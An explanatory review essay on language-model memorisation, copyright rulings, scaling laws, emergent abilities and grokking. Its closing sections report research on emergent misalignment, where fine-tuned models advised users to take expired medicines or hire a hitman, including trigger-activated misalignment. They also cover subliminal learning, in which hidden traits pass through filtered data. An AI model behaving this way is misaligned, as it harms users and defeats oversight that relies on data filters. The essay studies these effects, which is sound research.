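*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization of individual books instead of averages. The study tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. At every tenth character of each book, it took 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so a model that gave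 every correct token 90% would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. The study counted the 50 tokens as extracted if their probability was at least one in 1,000.

Across Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages, but for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the extracted endings covered 96.3% of the book. The next table uses a stricter threshold, a probability of at least one in 100, and adds *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

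| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine how much of it a model stores. Most models had memorised very little of most of the books. In one intermediate case, the endings extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but nearly 80% when the prompts had 800 tokens.

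Two controls support these figures. Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages from one of the books, such as lines from the King James Bible. The Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published after their training. In the new book for which the paper gives details, every other ending had a probability at least a trillion times lower than the threshold.

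The model produced each short ending from a prompt taken from the book, so these results do not show that anyone could recover a whole book. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case.

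The 8-billion-parameter model has an estimated capacity of 28.8 billion bits, which is more than enough to store a whole book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which take about 2.2 million bits even without compression, or less than a ten-thousandth of that capacity. We therefore cannot tell from a model's total capacity whether it has stored a given book.

A book's popularity seems to matter, probably because famous books are widely copied and quoted on the web. But popularity cannot be the only cause, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 3.9% and 5.8%. Cooper and colleagues point to choices made in training, and write that the reasons some data are memorised are "not fully understood". Because they picked half of the books by hand, including many famous ones, their results do not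 show how much of Books3 as a whole the models contain.

### When it pays to memorise

Is memorisation only a fault, or does it help? The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may need it to come close to the best possible accuracy. His argument concerns labels. Informally, a learning method memorises the label of a training example if the trained model gets that example right but would probably have got it wrong had the example been missing from the training set. The degree of memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

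P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

The argument depends on a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial part of the data. Suppose half of all animal photographs show common kinds, and the other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare kinds, so each rare kind accounts for one photograph in 20,000. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 3,030 of the rare kinds will appear exactly once. These kinds make up 15% of new photographs. If a label learned from a single photograph carries over to others of the same kind, a model that memorises the single examples will label these new photographs correctly. With ten possible labels, a model that ignores the single examples can only guess and gets a tenth of these photographs right, so its overall accuracy is nearly 14 percentage points lower.

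Many one-off examples are useless because they are mislabelled or belong to kinds that will rarely come up again. The training data alone does not distinguish them from the useful ones, so the learner does best to memorise them all, provided most labels are correct.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this on image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network without each example in turn would take far too long, so they developed a faster way to estimate how leaving one out affects accuracy on that example and on every test image. As expected, the networks had memorised outliers and wrong labels. They had also memorised examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that has memorised rare examples can also handle new combinations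 of them.

How much memorisation helps depends on the shape of the tail. If the rare half of the photographs came from a million kinds instead of 10,000, nearly every rare training example would be the only one of its kind, but those kinds would make up only about 0.25% of new photographs, so memorising the examples would gain almost nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theorems apply to typical datasets, and notes that memorising is harmful when many labels are wrong. *SoK* (2023), another survey, adds that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example.

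The argument has a more serious problem as an explanation of verbatim memorisation. To answer a question about a rare animal, a model needs the fact but not the sentence it appeared in. Brown and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks force any accurate learner to retain irrelevant details of its examples, but they constructed those tasks for that purpose. The passages language models recite most readily are also the most repeated, not the rarest. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), removing duplicates from the training text reduced memorisation by up to ten times and improved the models overall. Much of what language models store word for word is therefore unnecessary for accuracy. Feldman's argument better explains why training methods that can memorise single examples perform so well.

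### Image generators and the courts

Image generators can also store training pictures, and Carlini and others extracted some from diffusion models in 2023. As with text, the total amount stored is limited. Stable Diffusion's weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, about one part in 64,000 of its roughly 220-terabyte training collection, according to figures from an English case quoted in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

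Courts have had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. If it does, copyright law could allow a court to order the model destroyed as an infringing copy, and a company that publishes the model's weights could be distributing a copy with every download.

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week. The High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the judge held that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns. The court accepted expert evidence that the weights could not store all the training images. That is correct, but the *Harry Potter* result shows why it does not settle whether a model stores a particular work.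 In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Tobitt (2025).

The Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German music collecting society. OpenAI agreed that it had used the song lyrics in training. Its models returned them when asked simple questions, such as what a song's refrain was, and the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be coincidence. The court concluded that the model itself contained a reproduction of the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. The court's position fits the technical evidence fairly well. Nobody can point to the parameters that hold a given verse, but a long, distinctive text that appears in the output and not in the prompt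 must be encoded in them somewhere.

On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, which runs a music generator. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited four acts for six compositions, including memorisation in the model. Suno can appeal, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI judgment is already under appeal.

Cooper and Lemley's team report that two US court decisions found that training can be fair use, a legal exception for certain unlicensed uses, though with significant limits. They add that US courts had not been receptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative work. But they conclude that some models could be derivative works of some books, which would have to be shown separately for each book and model.

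In the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the court on the case, concludes that the questions about training are hypothetical because nothing indicates that Google trained its models on those articles. If the judges agree, they can decide the case without ruling on what a trained model contains.

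## Why do some abilities appear suddenly when the average error falls smoothly?

A language model's loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so learning a new skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, hardly changes it. The loss falls smoothly as models get larger, and developers can extend the curve to predict the loss of models they have not yet trained. But performance on some skills stays no better than guessing as models grow, then improves abruptly.

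### The curve and what it predicts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured the loss on text from outside the training set. It followed a power law, meaning that it varied as a fixed power of the resources used. For computation, they found

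L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the amount of computation, divided as well as possible between model size and training time, and C₀ is a constant. The number of parameters and the number of tokens follow laws of the same form, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. The trend for computation held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

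Under this law, using ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67. Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by another 11%, so halving it takes about a million times as much computation.

This law cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters and fitted

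L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The floor of 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The formula gives it a loss of 1.937, which is 0.247 above the floor. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a tenfold increase in computation, divided equally between the two, multiplies each by 3.16. The predicted loss is then 1.865, or 0.175 above the floor. The loss above the floor has fallen by 29%, but the total loss has fallen by only 4%. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

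Such small differences in loss can matter a great deal. DeepMind had trained its earlier model Gopher with about as much computation as Chinchilla, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, just 0.056 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model used to fit the formula, so its success was a real test of the forecast.

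### Why a good fit is not an explanation

The formula describes how the loss falls but does not explain why it falls this way or why it should continue to. Its details also depend on how researchers train their models and count the parameters. Kaplan's group advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the fact that Kaplan's group used the same schedule of step sizes for every length of training. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy just by changing whether they counted the parameters that store the vocabulary.

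The shape of the formula is also open to revision. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) report in *Skaling* that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a model has very little data or far more than usual for its size, because it treats the effects of size and data as independent. They reduced the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 by adding one exponent that links size and data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* sensibly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

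Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before anyone could derive them. They write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what determines its exponent.

The most common explanation looks to the data. Zipf's law, for instance, says that a few words are very common and a great many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. Suppose that the same is true of the separate things a model has to learn, so that the k-th most common one matters in proportion to k^−(1+a). If a model has learned the n most common, the importance of everything it has yet to learn is

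Σ k^−(1+a) over k > n, which is roughly n^(−a)/a

The loss is then a power law in n. On this account, a model could learn each skill suddenly while its average loss fell smoothly, because each skill contributes little to the average. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a simple case exactly. In its toy language model, word frequencies that follow Zipf's law are enough to produce a scaling law when the model is too narrow to represent every word separately.

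A theory of this kind is more convincing if it predicts the exponent before anyone trains the models. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes such a prediction for the amount of training data from two properties of the text. One is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance r between them, roughly as r^(−β). The other is how fast a model's avoidable uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer, roughly as r^(−γ) for a context of r tokens.

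In a training set of D tokens, chance produces apparent links of strength about 1/√D, and a model cannot distinguish weaker real links from these. Setting r^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest distance the model can use, r = D^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

avoidable loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a model use a context 3.7 times as long and cut its avoidable loss by 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. In both cases, the loss of newly trained transformers fell at about the predicted rate, though no part of the prediction had been fitted to those curves.

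The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They could also test the theory only up to distances of a few dozen tokens, whereas current models read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

Other results from 2026 challenge the idea that the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The loss followed a power law even though neither that network nor the walks contained one.

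Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents of current language models do not depend on the details of the data at all. They derive

L = a/D^(1/3) + b/N^(1/3) + L₀

where the data and the design affect only the constants a, b and L₀. The exponent for data comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As these probabilities become concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink in a way that slows further learning to a power law of one third, whatever the text. The exponent for size comes partly from superposition, because the interference between overlapping features falls in proportion to a layer's width, and partly from layers that average out one another's errors.

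As evidence, they point out that Hoffmann's group reported a data exponent of 0.28 and that a later analysis of the same experiments gave 0.37, both close to one third. That is encouraging, but the difference between two careful fits also shows that the measurements determine the exponent only loosely. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on simpler and simpler imitations of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily, so the data seem to matter, at least in small experiments. Liu and Gore suggest that both views could be right at different times, with the data setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later, as the model becomes more certain. They say that their hypothesis needs more testing.

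### Skills that jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not predict it. The paper collected dozens of examples, mostly from tests in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. Typically, models did no better than guessing over several orders of magnitude of computation, and then the next larger model did much better.

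| Ability | Model family | Parameters of the first model to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears depends on the model family and its training data as well as the task. On a similar arithmetic test, Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can make an ability appear in smaller models.

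The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole answer right |
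|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

As a model improves, the number of steps it gets right rises steadily. But if only a perfect answer earns credit, the model seems to go suddenly from hardly being able to do the task to usually succeeding. This all-or-nothing score multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right, whereas the loss adds up their logarithms and so changes steadily, like the count of correct steps.

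If this account is right, a score that gives partial credit should make a jump disappear, and an all-or-nothing score should create a jump where there was none. Schaeffer's group confirmed both predictions. Jumps in language tasks became smooth curves when the group gave partial credit. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that an image model whose abilities nobody had described as emergent appeared to improve suddenly when the group used an all-or-nothing score.

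### What the scoring does not explain

The jump is real for someone who needs the whole answer, even if a different score shows smooth improvement. A calculation with one wrong step in ten is still wrong, so the user goes from a model that almost always fails to one that usually succeeds. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer measure should still count as emergent, which is largely a question of definition. Schaeffer's argument is useful in practice because researchers may be able to predict such an ability by measuring how often a model gets the individual steps right.

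Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found evidence that supported it. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they called the explanation incomplete because several jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have only one step to score, so small errors can't multiply over a long answer.

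*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this more directly on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Alongside the share of correct answers, it used two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, added up over the options. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75 on every question, and any real knowledge should lower this. All three measures stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. This held for both partly and fully trained models.

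This is the best evidence that some thresholds do not come from the scoring method, although "sudden" may be too strong a word. The study plots ability against loss, and according to the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in computation lowers a large model's loss by only about 0.07. An improvement that looks steep on this graph could therefore be spread over a very wide range of computation.

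Wei and colleagues suggest that a threshold could exist because a task needing a certain number of consecutive operations may require at least that many layers. Many of the jumps could also share a cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the supposed abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the use of examples given in the prompt. If so, models could improve on dozens of tests at about the same size because they had become better at using examples, without acquiring dozens of new skills.

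### Grokking

Researchers can examine a sudden improvement much more closely in a network small enough to analyze part by part. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles generated by simple rules and withheld some of the answers for testing. One task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed value p, much as 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. If p is 97, there are 9,409 pairs of numbers to add, and guessing gets about 1% of the answers right.

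The networks soon answered all the training sums correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. An experimenter who expected overfitting would have stopped there. Training continued, and much later the accuracy on new sums rose sharply, in some cases to 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking. With fewer training examples, the networks needed more training before they generalised.

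Image networks trained on partly random labels learned in the reverse order, fitting the noise last. Accuracy alone cannot show what changed inside the grokking network during the long period without progress. Nanda and colleagues investigated this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) by working out how a one-layer transformer that had grokked modular addition produced its answers.

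The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a clock with p hours, the number a corresponds to an angle of wa, where w is 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which a network can do with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, even if the sum wraps around, because angles repeat after a full turn.

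A single frequency would be unreliable. With p = 97 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the choice. At k = 30, the same neighbours score −0.36. The network adds the scores for several "key frequencies", and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Nobody had programmed this method into the network.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. They computed the network's loss using only the key frequencies, which shows how well the general method works by itself. They then computed it with only those frequencies deleted, which shows how well the network does without the method. Both measures changed steadily well before accuracy on new sums rose. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, the general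 method grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. Accuracy rises sharply when the method is complete, and training then removes the parts that did the memorising.

Grokking does not require a penalty on large weights, although Nanda's networks were trained with one. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found it in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent without the penalty. Gromov also wrote down formulas for weights that solve the task and showed that training arrives at the same features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) notes that other network designs can learn a different algorithm for the same sums.

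It is less clear how much grokking can teach us about large models. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, but the effect was sometimes weaker, and researchers could switch it on or off by changing the size of the starting weights. In a review attached to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the work and that a small model and a clean task made it unusually easy. Grokking also happens while a single network is training, whereas emergent abilities appear when researchers compare networks of different sizes.

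Even so, grokking shows that a sudden change in behaviour can follow from a gradual change inside a network. Researchers cannot yet use it to forecast such changes, because they derived the gradual measures from the finished network and would not have known which frequencies to track before the first network had grokked.

### Forecasting a larger model

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss well if they keep the design and the kind of data roughly the same. The formula of Videau and colleagues accurately predicted the results of larger training runs from small ones chosen because they needed little computation. This took about a tenth of the computation that an even spread of runs would need.

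Even where Schaeffer's account applies, predicting an ability from the loss is harder than predicting the loss itself. Suppose a developer expects the next model to get between 96% and 98% of steps right. For tasks of ten steps, that means a success rate between 66% and 82%, which is a useful forecast. For tasks of 100 steps, it means a success rate between 2% and 13%. The longer the task, the more precisely the developer has to know the accuracy per step. These figures also assume that steps are independent, which real steps are not, since a model may notice and correct a mistake or may build on it.

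If small models perform at chance by every available measure, there is no trend from which to predict how larger models will perform. Even informed people can badly misjudge such a case. On the test of word meanings in the first table, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was at fault. PaLM had much the same design and succeeded at 540 billion parameters. The 2025 survey still describes emergent abilities as difficult to foresee from smaller models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both the jumps and the objection to them.

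The laws described here predict the loss before post-training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and many current models also search through possible solutions before they reply. A forecast based only on the loss therefore leaves out much of what determines these models' abilities.

Forecasters can also track only abilities that someone has thought to test. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not explicitly train a language model for most of the tasks it can perform from a prompt, and that we probably do not know all of these tasks.

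## Why can training on a narrow task change how a language model behaves elsewhere?

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to teach it a particular task or style. Sometimes this also changes how the model behaves on topics unrelated to the examples. In other cases, a model learns a fact in one form but cannot use it in another form that seems equivalent.

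### Insecure code and harmful answers

In February 2025, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after they had fine-tuned it on insecure computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in a later journal article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The training data were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But when a user wrote that they were bored, it also suggested taking expired medicines, and when a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, it advised them to consider hiring a hitman.

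The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, with "misalignment" meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. They measured it by asking eight open-ended questions many times and having GPT-4o score the answers for harm and coherence. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the eight questions had been selected, and that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

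Betley and colleagues used three controls. One group of models learned from secure code. Another learned to comply with harmful requests, which the insecure-code models usually still refused. The most informative group learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the training data had asked for it openly, for example to teach a class about security. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The researchers therefore suggested that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers imply, not just on the code.

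Other training data have the same effect. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Fine-tuning on number sequences written by a model told to be "evil and misaligned" also produced misalignment. These sequences often included numbers such as 666, and the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Models that had never been through post-training also became misaligned, so post-training cannot be the sole cause.

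*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict this finding in a preregistered survey conducted before the result was widely known.

### A persona inside the model

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones, from the text it is first trained on. If it is later trained on bad answers to a narrow task, strengthening its tendency to write like a malicious speaker makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss, but that tendency also affects its answers on every other topic.

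Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features, and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added or subtracted each candidate feature's direction while the model was writing, a technique called steering. The feature with the largest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were related to sarcasm.

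Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow field also made it broadly misaligned, although no one had shown it any bad answers to copy. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so this result suggests that training strengthened something already present in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

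OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad advice also makes features linked to explanation and advice less active. Restoring the feature whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in all the models tested. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four models with public weights, and steering the models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

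This does not explain why training teaches the model more than how to write bad code. Soligo and colleagues showed that a narrow solution exists. A model learned it when they added a term to the loss that penalises departures from the original model's probabilities. Without this term, training found the general solution, which had a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances. This resembles Chatterjee and Zielinski's small linear model, in which the weight on a feature shared by all the examples grew fastest. In the insecure programs, the shared feature may be a careless or hostile author, which would explain all their different flaws.

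Nadaf tested the idea in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's activity on identical text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless versus careful. The differences lay along similar directions for four unrelated topics. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activity raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment does not separate their effect on broad misalignment from their effect on learning that task.

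### Disputes about the cause and the cure

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model simply takes on an evil persona. For each test question, they measured the distance between the original model's activity on that question and its average activity on the training questions. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to questions that had been closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told a model to be evil, distance was not consistently related to harm.

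They also found that the direction of misalignment, supposedly shared across training datasets, sometimes differs between them. In the model Olmo, bad medical and bad financial advice produced very similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the cosine for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%. The format of the data seems to explain much of this difference. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved misalignment on average.

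These results are evidence against a single evil persona that works the same way everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker explanation, in which models have several persona features and different data strengthen different ones. Wang and colleagues had found that different training sets activated different combinations of these features.

Li and colleagues call the effect predictable, but their measure predicts only which questions will be affected most if a model becomes misaligned. Nobody could have used it in 2024 to predict that training on insecure code would lead to advice about hitmen. They also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) support the main point in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they were also able to predict alignment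 scores on different questions from activity recorded before fine-tuning.

Giving insecure code a legitimate purpose has not prevented misalignment in every experiment. In Nadaf's experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code came with an educational purpose. However, the first step of training pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when no such purpose was given. Intent may therefore matter, but too little to show in the answers of a model of this size.

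The effect looked easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, urge caution about such cures. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and 40 safe examples seemed to cure its misalignment. The model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Their experiment does not show whether length also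 affected OpenAI's result.

Misalignment is hard to measure in all these studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger was in the user's message, so a test without the trigger would miss the misalignment.

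### A preference passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training data contain something bad, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

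The experiment begins with a "teacher", a language model given an instruction such as "You love owls". The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers, then ask it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

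The replication confirmed the effect, but it varied widely. In the most striking case, a Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for a control version of the model. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly. For some animals, including dogs and elephants, the student became less likely to name the animal its teacher preferred. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

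The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's number lists for one animal from the control lists, and it did barely better than guessing. Data can therefore pass a filter for unwanted content and still change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues was a partial precedent, since a network learned to recognise objects from patterns that people could not see. But those patterns reflected real regularities in photographs, and networks of different designs could use them, whereas a list of numbers has no such connection to owls. No one seems to have predicted subliminal learning in print, and Cloud's group presented its theorem together with the experiments.

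### Why the student and the teacher need a common start

Cloud's group found that transfer mostly failed when the student and the teacher were different models. The theorem explains why a common start helps. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start with, and θ₀ + Δ those of the teacher after a small change Δ. Let J be a table that records how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent changes the student's parameters by

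s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To find out whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δ·s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on some other loss, then moving along Δ lowers that loss, and the student's step cannot raise that loss as long as both steps are small.

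For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as the same model, with two weights, both zero, and two outputs: a cat score of w₁ + 2w₂ and a number score of 2w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its weights to (0.1, 0.2), which also raises its number score to 0.4. We then train the student to match only the teacher's number score. After one step of size 0.1, the student's weights are (0.08, 0.04), and its cat score has risen from 0 to 0.16. If the student had started at (1, 0) instead, its number score would have been 2, and the same step would have lowered that score toward the teacher's and cut its cat score from 1 to 0.36.

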